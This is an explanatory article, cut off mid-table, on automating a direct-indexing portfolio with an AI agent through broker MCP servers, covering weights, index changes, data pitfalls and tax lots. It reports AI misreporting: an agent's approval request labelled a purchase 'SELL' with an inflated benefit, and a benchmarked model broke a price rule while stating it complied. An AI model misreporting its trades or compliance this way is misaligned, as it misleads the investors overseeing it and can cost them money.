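# Using an AI agent to trade a self-built index portfolio through a broker: what can and cannot be automated safely

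## What an index replica is and how an AI agent reaches a brokerage account

An index replica is a portfolio of individual stocks that an investor buys to match a stock index, instead of buying a fund that follows the index. Brokers usually call this direct indexing. It used to be for wealthy investors, because buying and adjusting hundreds of small holdings ran up commissions. According to Fidelity's *Direct indexing in detail*, zero-commission trading and fractional shares made it accessible to smaller accounts. The holdings still have to be adjusted to match the index, and some brokers now let customers hand part of that work to an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling software tools.

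### The index and its copy

A stock index is a list of companies and a rule for how much each one counts. The S&P 500 covers 500 of the largest publicly traded US companies and counts each in proportion to its market value, roughly the share price times the number of shares open to public trading. A company's weight is its portion of the total.

Suppose an investor puts 100,000 dollars into a replica of a 500-stock US index in a taxable account. If Apple has a weight of 6%, the replica holds 6,000 dollars of Apple. It holds 20 dollars of a company near the bottom of the list with a weight of 0.02%. The average holding is 200 dollars.

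Rebalancing means trading to bring the holdings back to their target weights. Price moves alone create little need for it in an index of this kind, because a stock that doubles in price takes up more of both the portfolio and the index. Holdings move away from their targets when one company replaces another in the index, a company issues or buys back shares, dividends arrive as cash, or the investor adds money.

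Tracking error measures how much the replica's return varies around the index's return. Analysts usually compute it as the standard deviation of the daily or monthly differences between the two. A replica that trails the index by exactly 0.1 percentage points every month has a tracking error of zero, even though it falls steadily further behind. One that runs half a percentage point ahead in March and half a point behind in April ends up about level but does have tracking error. Both the average gap and its variation matter to someone who wants a faithful copy.

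### Reasons to build one, and what the alternatives cost

The main reason is tax. Even in a good year for the index some of its members fall, and an investor who owns them one by one can sell the losers and set the losses against gains made elsewhere. The owner of an index fund holds a single security and cannot reach the losses inside it. (US law disallows the loss if the investor buys the same stock back too soon, under the wash sale rule.)

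Wealthfront, a US online investment manager, has published results for a service that does this automatically. Between December 2024 and November 2025, its S&P 500 accounts harvested nearly 46 million dollars of losses. The company estimates that this saved clients over 16 million dollars in tax, or 4.54% of the average portfolio's value, which would be 4,540 dollars on a 100,000-dollar portfolio. The estimate assumes that clients can use the losses. At the tax rate of about 35% implied by the company's two totals, saving 4,540 dollars takes about 13,000 dollars of losses. An investor with no capital gains can deduct only 3,000 dollars of that from other income in a year, saving about 1,050 dollars at the same rate, and has to carry the rest forward. Harvesting also postpones some tax rather than eliminating it, because replacement shares bought at a lower price produce a larger gain when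 the investor sells them.

The second reason is that investors can leave out stocks they don't want. An employee with a lot of stock in her own company can exclude that company, and someone who objects to an industry can exclude the companies in it. Each exclusion adds to the tracking error, especially when the excluded company is large.

The third reason, avoiding the fund's fee, is weak. Broad index funds cost an average of 0.09% a year in 2025, according to Morningstar's *US Fund Fee Study 2026* (2026). For index funds that hold stocks and trade on an exchange (ETFs), the average was 0.14% in the Investment Company Institute's *Mutual Fund and ETF Fees Remained Near Historic Lows in 2025* (2026). TheStreet lists two of the most popular S&P 500 funds at 0.03%. Managed replicas from other providers cost more than Wealthfront's S&P 500 service, according to fees the comparison site Investing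 in the Web checked in September 2026. Wealthfront (2026) charges 0.09%, the same as the average broad index fund, and accepts accounts from 5,000 dollars.

| Way to hold the index | Yearly fee | Cost on 100,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest S&P 500 ETFs | 0.03% | 30 dollars |
| Fidelity, self-managed baskets of stocks | 4.99 dollars a month | about 60 dollars |
| Wealthfront, managed replica | 0.09% | 90 dollars |
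| Average index equity ETF | 0.14% | 140 dollars |
| Public, managed replica | 0.19% | 190 dollars |
| Charles Schwab, managed replica | 0.40% | 400 dollars |

A self-built replica therefore saves the investor 30 dollars a year compared with the cheapest fund and 90 compared with Wealthfront. An AI subscription at 10 dollars a month would cost more than either saving. A few careless trades would too, since buying 6,000 dollars of stock at a price half a percent too high loses 30 dollars. The case for building a replica oneself has to rest on the freedom to copy any index and to set one's own rules about what to sell and when. TheStreet calls building a portfolio of all the S&P 500 stocks by hand "monumentally challenging" for an individual, and an agent could take over that work.

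### How a language model reaches a broker

A language model produces text and cannot log in to an account or send an order by itself. It acts through an application such as Claude or ChatGPT. When the model writes a request in an agreed, structured form, known as a tool call, the application runs the matching program and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. The model can then make another call based on that result, and this loop makes it an agent.

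A broker's API (application programming interface) is the fixed set of requests that the broker's computers accept from other programs, such as "list the positions" or "place this order". Brokers' APIs differ in their commands and login procedures, so each pairing of an AI application with a broker used to need its own connecting software. The AI company Anthropic developed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives these connections one common form.

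Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how an AI application, or host, connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools and passes requests to the system behind it. The application first requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs it takes. The application passes this list to the model, which chooses the tools to use. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a server limit the list to tools that the user's permissions cover. A broker can therefore leave the order tool out of a read-only connection, which is a much stronger safeguard than instructing the model not to trade.

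MCP standardises the messages, but it has no rules about which trades make sense or when a person has to agree to one.

Either the broker or the customer can run the server. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* describes a server run by the broker, where the customer signs in on the broker's login screen and the password never reaches the AI company. As of November 2025, Alpaca, a US broker that caters to people who trade through software, gave out a server program for customers to run on their own computers or host themselves, with the account's access keys in the program's settings.

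### One sale, from sentence to fill

Suppose the investor holds 24 Apple shares at 250 dollars each, or 6,000 dollars, and types "sell 5% of my Apple shares". The tool names below come from Glama's *alpaca-mcp-server*, a directory entry for Alpaca's official server.

The application sends the model this sentence along with the list of tools. The sentence doesn't include a number of shares, so the model calls `get_open_position` for the symbol AAPL. The server forwards the request to Alpaca's API, which returns a position of 24 shares. Five percent of that is 1.2 shares. The model may then call `get_stock_latest_quote` for the current price. It then calls `place_stock_order` with the symbol AAPL, the side "sell", a quantity of 1.2, the type "limit", a limit price of 249.50 dollars and an instruction for the order to expire at the end of the day. It can also add an order identifier, a unique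 label that lets the broker recognise an accidental repeat.

The schema for this call can require a symbol and a quantity, but it cannot check whether 1.2 is the quantity the investor meant. Interactive Brokers offers customers one sample request that reduces an Apple position by 5% and another that trims any holding above 15% of the account down to 10%. An agent that confused "by 5%" with "down to 5%" would cut Apple from 6% of the replica to 5%, selling 4 shares instead of the 1.2 the investor wanted to sell. The broker would accept either order because both are valid.

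According to Alpaca's *Placing Orders*, an order's status is usually "new" at first, which means that the broker has received the order and routed it to the market, not that anything has been sold. The status may then change to "partially filled" and to "filled" once the whole quantity has traded, or the order may end as "canceled", "expired" or "rejected". The agent has to make another call, for example `get_order_by_client_id`, to find out which. If it tells the investor "I have sold 1.2 shares" after only the first reply, it is reporting a sale that may not have happened.

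At Interactive Brokers, the agent's part in the same request ends earlier by default. The agent prepares an instruction, and the customer reviews it and submits the order. Customers who have qualified for a separate mode can let the agent trade without approving each order.

### Order types, fractions and rehearsals

A market order generally trades at once at the best available price, but that price isn't guaranteed. A limit order sets the worst acceptable price and trades only at that price or better, so it may not trade at all. *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) updated in August 2026, gives the example of a market order for 1,000 shares quoted at 3 dollars, where the first 500 trade at 3 dollars and the rest at a higher price.

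Market orders complete the replica portfolio but may fill at poor prices. Limit orders prevent that but can leave gaps when the market moves away, and each gap adds tracking error until someone notices it. The orders here average a couple of hundred dollars, so they will seldom use up the shares on offer. A sudden price jump between the quote and the trade is a more likely problem. Setting the limit slightly above the current price for purchases, or slightly below it for sales, guards against such jumps while still letting most orders through.

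Small holdings also require fractional shares, which are holdings of less than one whole share. If the target is 20 dollars and the share price is 80 dollars, the replica needs a quarter of a share. With whole shares only, the investor would hold either nothing or four times the right amount. Many brokers accept an order in dollars and calculate the fraction themselves. In an old Alpaca tutorial, for example, an order for 150 dollars of Apple bought about 1.184 shares. However, Alpaca's MCP server accepts a dollar amount only for a market order. An investor who also wants a price limit has to supply the number of shares, so the agent or a script has to do the division.

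Customers cannot transfer fractional shares to another broker and have to sell them first, which may lead to taxes and fees, according to *Investing in Fractional Shares*, a guide from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator. An investor with a fractional share in nearly every one of 500 stocks would have to make hundreds of small taxable sales to change brokers.

Paper trading lets the investor rehearse all this without money. The agent sends orders as usual, and the broker simulates the trades from live prices. Alpaca's *Paper Trading* describes a simulated account that opens with 100,000 dollars by default. The simulation randomly fills one in ten orders only partly, so a first purchase of 500 stocks would produce around 50 partial fills and show whether the agent handles them. The rehearsal is incomplete because the simulation pays no dividends, charges no regulatory fees, ignores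 price slippage from delays, and will fill an order larger than the number of shares really on offer.

The paper account accepts the same commands as the live one, so testing is realistic, but the two accounts are easy to confuse. Alpaca's MCP server starts in paper mode, and a user can switch it to real money by changing one setting and supplying the matching keys. In its launch announcement, Alpaca told users to check which kind of account their keys belong to.

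### From one order to five hundred

"Keep my portfolio matched to the index" is also a single sentence, but it sets off a much longer chain than the Apple sale:

1. **Index data.** The agent obtains the current members of the index and their weights.
2. **Order list.** It compares the targets with the holdings and works out every purchase and sale that the rebalancing requires.
3. **Tax choice.** For each sale, someone or something decides which tax lot to sell, a lot being shares bought at one time and price.
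4. **Submission.** The orders go to the broker, one tool call after another.
5. **Fills.** Some orders trade in full, some in part and some not at all.
6. **Reconciliation.** The agent compares its own record of orders and holdings with the broker's.

An error early in the chain carries through to every later step. If the agent starts from last quarter's list of index members, the investor will own the wrong portfolio even if the agent calculates, submits and reconciles the trades correctly.

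### An early user: Vibe Trade

People already use agents this way. In March 2026 a developer who posts as raunaqvaisoha presented an open-source program called Vibe Trade on the technology forum Hacker News, in a post that the reader site frontpage reproduces. He used to build portfolios that copied an index and then forget to rebalance them. He and a friend built the program, which connects Anthropic's models to Dhan, an Indian broker. The user writes a strategy in a text file, and his example is an instruction to replicate the Nifty Defense Index, a group of Indian defence stocks, and rebalance weekly. He writes that rebalancing was the first use that made the program feel useful rather than like a demonstration. This is his account of his own product, and he gives no figures on how closely the portfolio followed the index.

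In this design, ordinary code checks prices and times every 30 seconds and calls the model only when a condition requires reasoning. The model then prepares an order, which the program holds until the user approves it. The developer argues that a model alone has no lasting memory, no trustworthy record of its actions and no hard limit on spending, so software outside the model has to supply them.

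*The agentic harness for autonomous trading*, Vibe Trade's documentation, describes exceptions to the approval rule. The agent may fetch quotes and positions freely but normally needs approval to place an order. A "hard order", however, is placed as soon as a price condition is met, without approval at that moment. The documentation treats creating the condition as the user's consent, but in its example of a day-trading strategy, the agent created the conditions itself. An autonomous mode also lets the agent trade within limits the user has written into the strategy.

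In the same example, the agent asked the user to approve closing a short position, a bet on a falling price, in the oil company ONGC. Closing a short position means buying shares, and the log records a purchase of 11 shares, but the request was headed "SELL". The agent also put the benefit of acting at once at about 5.30 rupees a share, while the prices in the request give 1.29. The user approved it within a couple of minutes. The order was the right one for closing the position, so the mistakes did no damage here, but they were in the text meant to help a person catch mistakes.

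Vibe Trade has a tool that returns the symbol, name and industry of each company in any index on India's National Stock Exchange. The documentation doesn't list weights among the returned fields, so an agent with only that tool could find out which stocks are in the defence index but would need another source for how much of each to buy.

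## From the index to an order list: data, weights and arithmetic

To build an order list, an agent needs the index's members and their weights, the value of the portfolio and the number of shares the investor already holds. The rest is multiplication, division and subtraction. Most mistakes come from old or incomplete data, and from having a language model repeat the same simple calculation 500 times.

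### Weights, targets and orders

In the S&P 500, each stock's weight is proportional to its float-adjusted market value, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Mathematics Methodology*. The float, meaning the shares open to public trading, excludes a controlling owner's stake, for example. The adjustment uses a number between 0 and 1 for each stock, which S&P Dow Jones Indices, in its *S&P Float Adjustment Methodology*, calls the investable weight factor. Other providers call it the free-float factor. The calculation has four steps:

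1. Weight = price × shares outstanding × free-float factor, divided by the sum of that product over all members.
2. Target dollars = weight × portfolio value.
3. Target shares = target dollars ÷ price.
4. Order = target shares − shares held. A positive result is a purchase and a negative one is a sale.

Suppose a company has 1 billion shares at 50 dollars each and 80% of them are in the float. Its float-adjusted value is 40 billion dollars. If the float-adjusted values of all the index members total 50 trillion dollars, the company's weight is 0.08%. Its target in the 100,000-dollar replica is therefore 80 dollars, or 1.6 shares. If the investor holds 1.5 shares, the order is to buy 0.1 of a share for 5 dollars.

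The company's share price is a factor in its weight, and converting dollars into shares divides by that price, so it cancels out. Target shares equal the portfolio's value times the company's floated shares, divided by the total value of the index. A perfect replica therefore owns the same fraction of every company's float, in this example one share in every 500 million, and price moves alone create no orders.

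The cancellation works only if the weight and the price come from the same moment. Suppose the agent uses last quarter's weights with today's prices, and the example stock has since risen 20% while the index has stayed flat. The investor's 80 dollars of stock are now worth 96, but the old weight still gives a target of 80, so the agent sells 16 dollars' worth of a stock the investor already held in the right amount. Across 500 stocks, old weights make the agent sell whatever has risen and buy whatever has fallen, and the sales can add to the tax bill.

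The first formula also depends on the index. The Dow Jones Industrial Average weights its 30 members by share price alone, so a portfolio with one share of each member matches it. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Something New with Something Old* (2021) put the cost of that portfolio at 5,180 dollars in May 2021. An agent that applied the market-value formula to the Dow would build the wrong portfolio even if its arithmetic were correct.

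### Drift bands and leftover cash

Holdings never match their targets exactly, and an agent that corrected every gap would send hundreds of orders worth a few cents each. A drift band sets how far a holding may move from its target before the agent trades.

A band of 0.05 percentage points is 50 dollars in this replica. That is tight for Apple, whose target is 6,000 dollars, but a stock with a 20-dollar target could be missing altogether without breaching it. A band of 20% of the target would detect the missing stock but allow Apple to be off by 1,200 dollars. Trading whenever a holding breaches either band covers both cases.

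Wealthfront's *S&P 500 Direct and Nasdaq-100 Direct Methodology White Paper* (2025) describes a program that looks for the portfolio with the best combination of tax savings and low tracking error, while keeping each stock's weight within a drift band, a set distance from its index weight. The program subtracts the square of the tracking error from the tax benefit, so doubling the tracking error quadruples the penalty.

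Cash builds up from dividends, sales, rounding and orders that don't fill. If 1,000 dollars stay uninvested in a year when the index gains 10%, the replica ends about 100 dollars behind the index, ignoring interest. That is more than three times the 30-dollar yearly cost of the cheapest index fund.

Some cash is useful, though, because purchases can cost slightly more than the quoted prices. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built KTD-FIN, a benchmark in which language models trade Chinese stocks with simulated money. They told the models to keep 1% to 3% of the portfolio in cash and to list sales before purchases, so that there would be enough money for the purchases. An investor replicating an index with fractional shares can keep less cash, since any purchase can be reduced to fit the amount available.

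It makes more sense to put a 15-dollar dividend into the stock furthest below its target than to spread it over 500 stocks at 3 cents each. *py-portfolio-index*, an open-source program that builds index portfolios through Alpaca, Robinhood and other brokers, has a setting that buys the stocks furthest below their targets first.

### Measuring how closely the copy follows

A yearly tracking error scales up the variation in the daily or monthly differences:

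Tracking error = standard deviation of (replica return − index return) × √(periods in a year)

The multiplier is √252 (about 15.9) for daily returns, since a year has about 252 trading days, and √12 (about 3.5) for monthly returns.

An old tutorial from Alpaca has enough data to try this out. It compares SPY, a large fund that follows the S&P 500, with a simulated portfolio of the fund's published holdings between 23 July and 21 August 2018. The fund gained 2.19% and the copy gained 2.18%. The daily differences have a standard deviation of about 0.04 percentage points, which gives an annualised tracking error of about 0.6%. Several of the largest differences reversed the next day, so the annualised figure overstates how far the copy strayed from the fund. Monthly returns smooth out such noise, but it takes a year or more to collect enough of them.

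The choice of index series also matters because S&P calculates both a price version of its indices and a total return version, which includes reinvested dividends. If dividends add 1.2% a year, a perfect replica appears to beat the price version by 1.2 percentage points. An agent that downloads the price version by mistake could therefore report a lead for a replica that trails the total return version by a full point a year. Tracking error would barely reveal this gap because the gap is steady.

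By the same reasoning, leaving a large stock off an order list matters much more than leaving off a small one. If the replica omits one stock and holds the rest in proportion, the tracking error equals that stock's weight times the yearly volatility of the gap between its return and the return of the other stocks. With an illustrative volatility of 30%, omitting a stock with a weight of 0.0265% adds a tracking error of 0.008%, or 8 dollars on 100,000, while omitting Apple adds 1.8%, or 1,800 dollars.

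### Tiny fractions, or fewer stocks

The home builder NVR has traded at about 6,000 dollars a share with a weight of about 0.0265% in the S&P 500. Its target in a 100,000-dollar replica is 26.50 dollars, or 0.0044 of a share. An investor limited to whole shares would need 6,000 ÷ 0.000265, or about 23 million dollars, for the target to reach one share. In 2021, S&P Dow Jones Indices did the same division for every member and took the largest result, about 10 million dollars, as the minimum for a full copy of the S&P 500 in whole shares.

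Even with fractional shares, a program that rounds to two decimal places turns an order for 0.0044 of a share of NVR into zero and never buys the stock. With three places, it buys 0.004 of a share for $24, which is 9% short of the target.

Rounding every order down to whole shares can leave much of the money uninvested. Alpaca's tutorial also tried to copy SPY this way with 10,000 dollars, and ended up with 21 stocks worth about 2,100 dollars and the rest in cash. Each order would have been valid, so a broker would have had no reason to reject it. An agent could easily repeat the mistake, because the sample code for *py-portfolio-index* switches fractional shares off. Some brokers also exclude certain stocks from fractional trading, so orders for those stocks still have to be rounded.

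The alternative is to hold a sample of the index, made up of the largest companies and some smaller ones chosen to keep the mix of industries and risks close to the index's. Wealthfront's S&P 500 accounts are partly samples, since the company skips positions that would be extremely small. A $5,000 account may hold 200 to 300 stocks, while one above $25,000 is likely to hold more than 400.

An older Wealthfront product gives an idea of the tracking error that comes from holding only some of an index's stocks. It follows an index of more than 3,500 US stocks by holding up to 100 of them directly and covering the rest with funds. Its tracking error from February 2015 to the end of 2024 was about 1.66% a year, measured on daily returns. If yearly gaps follow a bell curve, a 100,000-dollar account would end the year within 1,660 dollars of the index in about two years out of three. On average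 the product beat its index by 0.03% a year, so the gaps went in both directions. The 1.66% includes the effect of selling stocks for tax losses, and the funds reduce the effect of sampling, so it is only a rough guide to the tracking error of a 100-stock copy of the S&P 500.

With fractional shares, a $100,000 replica can hold every stock in the index. The remaining advantage of holding only a sample is that it takes fewer orders, so an agent has fewer chances to make a mistake.

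### One index change, day by day

On 23 June 2026, S&P announced that Honeywell's aerospace business would join the S&P 500 as a separate company. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Honeywell Aerospace Set to Join S&P 500 & S&P 100* (2026) sets out the steps:

- **29 June:** Honeywell Aerospace, with the ticker HONA, joins the index.
- **30 June:** The food company Conagra Brands leaves before trading opens.
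- **After the split:** The parent, Honeywell International, stays in the index under a new name, Honeywell Technologies.

The investor did not need to buy any HONA shares, because the parent's shareholders automatically receive shares in the new company in a spin-off. The index works the same way. Under S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Equity Indices Policies & Practices Methodology* (2026), a spun-off company normally enters at a price of zero at the close of the day before the split, when its value is still part of the parent's price. A replica with the right amount of Honeywell would therefore end up with the right amount of Honeywell Aerospace. The only correct trades were to sell Conagra and reinvest the proceeds.

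An agent could get this wrong even by applying the formulas correctly. Suppose the investor held 200 dollars of Honeywell, half of which moved into the new company. If the agent ran on 29 June before the broker had credited the new shares, it would find an index member with no matching holding and buy 100 dollars of it. The broker would then credit another 100 dollars, and the next run would sell the excess. Both trades are small but unnecessary, and the sale is taxable. Waiting until the new shares appear in the account avoids both trades.

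The extra day can also make simple checks fail. The index had one more company than usual on 29 June, so a program that accepted only the usual number would have rejected a correct list.

Notice periods for index changes vary. S&P announced on the evening of Friday 31 July that Ferguson Enterprises would join the index on Wednesday 5 August (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *Ferguson Enterprises Set to Join S&P 500*, 2026). That left two full trading days, so an agent that checked for changes once a month would probably have missed the date. When a merger removes a US company, S&P's general rule is to give at least one business day's notice.

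A long notice period also creates a risk that the agent will trade too early. On 4 December, S&P announced that Cheniere Energy and Roivant Sciences would replace Alexandria Real Estate Equities and Mosaic, effective before trading opens on 21 December, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Set to Add Cheniere Energy and Roivant Sciences* (2026). An agent that traded on the headline would spend about two weeks holding two stocks that had not yet joined the index and missing two that were still in it.

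S&P also announces changes to several indices in one table. The table in S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Bloom Energy, Illumina, and Everpure Set to Join S&P 500* (2026) has 42 rows, and only six concern the S&P 500. Five of those six companies appear a second time with the opposite action, because they moved to or from an index of smaller companies. Another row lists Honeywell Aerospace as a deletion from the S&P 100. The company stayed in the S&P 500, but an agent that looked only at the name and the word "deletion" would have sold it.

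### Sources for the index data

A language model can usually list most members of the S&P 500 from its training data, but that list will not include changes made after the data ends. Honeywell Aerospace, Ferguson, the three September additions and the two due in December are seven additions made or scheduled since late June. Three more appear in S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Vylor Added to the S&P 500; Twilio Set to Join S&P 500* (2026) and *SharkNinja Set to Join S&P 500* (2026). A model whose training data ended in the spring would omit all ten.

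Using remembered index weights can do more damage than using a remembered list of companies. Most companies newly added to the index are small, and leaving out a small stock hardly affects tracking. But if the model uses a remembered weight of 7% for Apple when the current figure is 6%, it buys 1,000 dollars too much Apple stock in a 100,000-dollar portfolio.

Zhu and colleagues found signs that a model's prior knowledge can easily influence its trading decisions. They gave a model figures derived only from prices and trading volumes. When the model could also see a stock's real ticker, it recommended buying more of what it called a "defensive blue-chip", a description the figures did not support. When they replaced the tickers with made-up codes and kept the figures the same, the model declined to trade in all 25 trials. They also cite earlier work in which instructions not to use outside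 memory failed. An agent that finds a blank in a table of weights might likewise fill it in from memory without saying so. Ordinary software can prevent this by accepting only symbols and weights that appear in that day's file.

| Source | Members | Weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | As of its training | Approximate and old | The figures carry no date |
| S&P's public notices | Changes only, with effective dates | None | The user needs a correct earlier list to apply them to |
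| A fund's published holdings | Full list | Yes, often with share counts | The fund also holds cash and may trade before or after the index changes |
| *py-portfolio-index* | Full list | Yes | Its index lists change only once a quarter |

A fund's holdings are the most convenient starting point. If they include share counts, the agent can scale those down instead of using weights. Suppose a 500-billion-dollar fund holds 8 million shares of the company in the first example. The replica is one five-millionth the size of the fund, so its target is 1.6 shares, as before. This method doesn't use the stock's price, so it also avoids mixing prices and weights from different days.

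S&P's notices are better for checking the list. A program can compare today's fund holdings with yesterday's and look for a notice explaining each addition or removal. If a change has no notice, the program should stop and ask the user. This check catches an incomplete download or a file for the wrong fund, but catching a wrong weight for a company that belongs on the list takes a separate comparison with the previous day's weights.

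### Tickers, share classes, splits and mergers

A company can change its ticker without changing anything an investor cares about. The data-storage company Everpure (2026), known as Pure Storage until February, announced that its ticker would change from PSTG to P on 17 April. It joined the S&P 500 in September. If a model uses the old symbol from its training data, the broker can't match the order to a current stock. One-letter tickers are also easy to lose. In a plain-text copy of S&P's September table, Everpure's ticker cell is missing, so a program that counts columns would read "Information Technology" as the ticker.

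Some companies have two classes of shares in the index. Alphabet, the owner of Google, trades as both GOOGL and GOOG, and each has its own weight. An agent that matches by company name may buy only one of them, or give each the combined weight. Punctuation causes similar trouble, since one data provider writes Berkshire Hathaway's class B shares as BRK.B and another as BRK-B. A program that treats these as different stocks will sell the shares it holds under one symbol and buy the same shares under the other.

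A stock split produces much larger errors. If Apple splits four for one, the investor's 24 shares at 250 dollars become 96 shares at 62.50, still worth 6,000 dollars. If the agent combines the new price with the old number of shares, it calculates a holding of 1,500 dollars and buys 72 more shares for 4,500. If it combines the old price with the new number of shares, it calculates 24,000 dollars and sells 72 shares. *py-portfolio-index* may reuse market data for up to an hour, which is harmless on most days but could matter on the morning of a split.

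A merger changes both the index and the account. In a cash takeover, cash replaces the target's stock in the account. An agent with an old member list would find the stock missing and try to buy it, though it no longer trades. In a takeover paid in shares, S&P increases the buyer's share count when it removes the target, and the investor receives the buyer's shares. The replica then needs little or no trading, provided the agent waits for the new shares to arrive.

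Companies issue and buy back shares all the time, but S&P generally saves the smaller changes for its quarterly update. An agent that takes the newest share count from a company's report can therefore calculate a weight that is more recent than the index's own, which is an error when the goal is to replicate the index.

### Position lists that arrive incomplete

The model receives the broker's list of holdings as text, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). An application can limit how many tokens a model reads or writes. If each position takes 150 tokens for its symbol, quantity, cost, value and gain, a list of 500 positions takes 75,000.

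*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a test in which models traded 20 large US stocks, gave every model room for 32,768 tokens. Only about 218 of the 500 positions would fit. KTD-FIN showed its models at most 100 candidate stocks at each step, from an index of 300, and limited their output to 32,768 tokens. These are experimental settings, and the limits in commercial applications vary by product.

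The order formula counts a position missing from the data as a holding of zero. If only 300 of the 500 positions reach the model, the agent orders the full target amount of each of the other 200. At an average of 200 dollars per position, those orders total 40,000 dollars of stock the investor doesn't need. The broker would reject most of them in an account with little cash, but in a margin account, where the broker lends money to buy stock, they could go through and leave the investor with 140,000 dollars of stock and a 40,000-dollar debt.

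The order list can be too long as well. At 70 tokens an order, 500 orders take 35,000 tokens, slightly more than KTD-FIN allowed. If the list starts with the sales and gets cut off, the agent may make all the planned sales but only some of the planned purchases.

Brokers report an account's total value separately from its individual positions, which makes an incomplete list easy to detect. If the positions and cash the agent received add up to 60,000 dollars but the broker reports 100,000, something is missing and no order should go out. The same comparison reveals a wrong share count after a split. It is more thorough to have a program fetch the positions, so that the full list never has to pass through the model.

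### The chance of an error in 500 orders

Suppose the model makes a mistake in any one order with probability p, and that a mistake in one order has no bearing on the next. The chance that all n orders are correct is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one wrong order is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The values of p below are illustrative:

| Chance of error per order | 4 orders (the December change) | 100 orders (a sample) | 500 orders (the full replica) |
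|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

A model that is right 999 times out of 1,000 has a 39% chance of making at least one mistake when it first buys the whole index. Routine index changes are much safer because they need only a few orders.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reverses this calculation to find how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it without a mistake falls to one half. With an error rate of 1% per step, the answer is 69 steps. With 0.1% it is 693, so a small gain in accuracy makes a much longer list feasible. The paper's experiments also showed that the assumption is weak, because a model's accuracy changes during a long task and models sometimes correct their own mistakes. Errors also tend to come in groups. For example, a model that reads the wrong column may get all 500 orders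 wrong at once. This grouping makes bad rebalancings rarer but worse.

Published tests give some evidence of models' actual error rates, though none had a model copy an index. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had models trade a single simulated stock under rules that a program enforced. The program rejected 8.9% of the orders from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% of those from Anthropic's Claude Fable and 18.9% of those from Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. At any of these rates, a list of 500 orders would almost certainly contain an invalid one.

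Those rates are probably higher than index trading would produce. On certain days, the simulated price jumped or fell by about 15% to test whether the models respected limits on price moves, and some of the prompts told them to maximise profit. GPT-6 Astra's rejection rate was 3.2% when the prompt described a cautious trader and 14.6% when it described an aggressive one. Some rejections also depended on account details that the models weren't given, but when Luo and colleagues supplied those details, the rates were still 7.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable.

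One case from an earlier round of their tests shows how little a model's written explanation proves. The rules banned trades at prices more than 10% away from the previous close. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that the price had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding" the limit, then submitted an order to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with all the rules.

In StockBench, agents sometimes miscalculated share quantities or broke the required format. Models that reason at length before answering made fewer arithmetic errors but more format errors. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of stocks. Between runs, the returns of the open model GPT-OSS-120B had a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points with 5 or 10 stocks, and 3.9 with 20 or 30. Some variation is natural when a model is choosing stocks, but replicating an index doesn't involve choosing stocks, so the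 same index data and holdings should produce the same order list every time. The tests used models from 2025 and at most 30 stocks.

KTD-FIN comes closest to the format of a rebalancing, because each model submits a list of orders with target weights or share numbers. A program rejects and records any order that is in the wrong format or for a stock outside the index. The published results don't include a rejection rate, so p can't be taken from this benchmark. After an invalid submission, the agent gets a limited number of further attempts, and if they all fail, it makes no trade. This is a sensible default for a replica too, since making a small index change a day late costs very little.

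All these programs catch orders that break a rule, but none would catch a valid order for the wrong number of shares, such as 16 where the target was 1.6. The next run can fill the gap left by a rejected order, whereas an oversized order goes through unless a separate limit on order size stops it.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

The model can call a program that reads the index file and the holdings, applies the formulas and returns a finished order list, rather than working out 500 orders itself. If this takes the model five steps with an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance that it makes a mistake falls from 39% to 0.5%. The program can also contain mistakes, but they are the same every time, so the user can find them by testing before any money is at stake.

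*py-portfolio-index* fetches the holdings from the broker, compares them with the target portfolio and produces a plan of orders. A plan-only setting provides a dry run by logging the trades without sending them, so the user or the model can read the plan first.

The program's built-in index lists are updated once a quarter, so a change like Ferguson's in August can be missing from them for weeks. By default, the program uses market orders and is set up for an investor who is adding money over time, which suits building a replica better than maintaining one. According to its documentation, the account balance may not yet reflect the last order when a user rebalances repeatedly. A second run started too early would use the old holdings and could order the same stocks again.

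An investor can also ask the model to write the program. Current models are good at this, and the job is short, but a program that runs without an error message can still calculate the wrong thing. A few tests with known answers expose most of the faults described above:

- Holdings that already match the targets should produce no orders.
- Removing one stock and leaving its value in cash should produce one purchase, for the full target amount.
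- A four-for-one split should produce no orders.
- Weights that add up to 97%, or positions that don't add up to the broker's total, should stop the program.
- The Honeywell data for 29 June, with the new shares not yet in the account, should produce no purchase of HONA.

A program that only applies the four formulas passes the first three tests if its data are consistent, but it fails the last. To pass that one, it needs a current list of pending spin-offs, mergers and splits. The model is better suited to maintaining this list than to doing the arithmetic. It can read S&P's notices each day, pick out the rows that concern the S&P 500 and enter the effective dates for the user to confirm. Most weeks have only a handful of entries, few enough for a person to check against the original notices.

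## Tax lots, wash sales and gains that cannot be undone

Trades that match the index exactly can still cost the investor more in tax than a year of fund fees. Every sale in a taxable account produces a gain or a loss, and its size depends on which shares the investor sells. Whether the investor can claim a loss also depends on what they buy in the weeks before and after the sale. This section covers US federal rules.

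### Two lots of the same stock

A tax lot is a group of shares of one stock bought at the same time and price. Its basis is what the shares cost, with some adjustments, and the gain on a sale is the proceeds minus the basis. An investor who adds money every month and buys all 500 stocks in the index each time creates 6,000 lots a year.

Suppose the replica holds 24 Apple shares, 14 bought at 170 dollars in March 2024 and 10 bought at 265 dollars in August 2026. The price is now 250 dollars, and rebalancing requires selling 4 shares.

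| Shares sold | Basis | Proceeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
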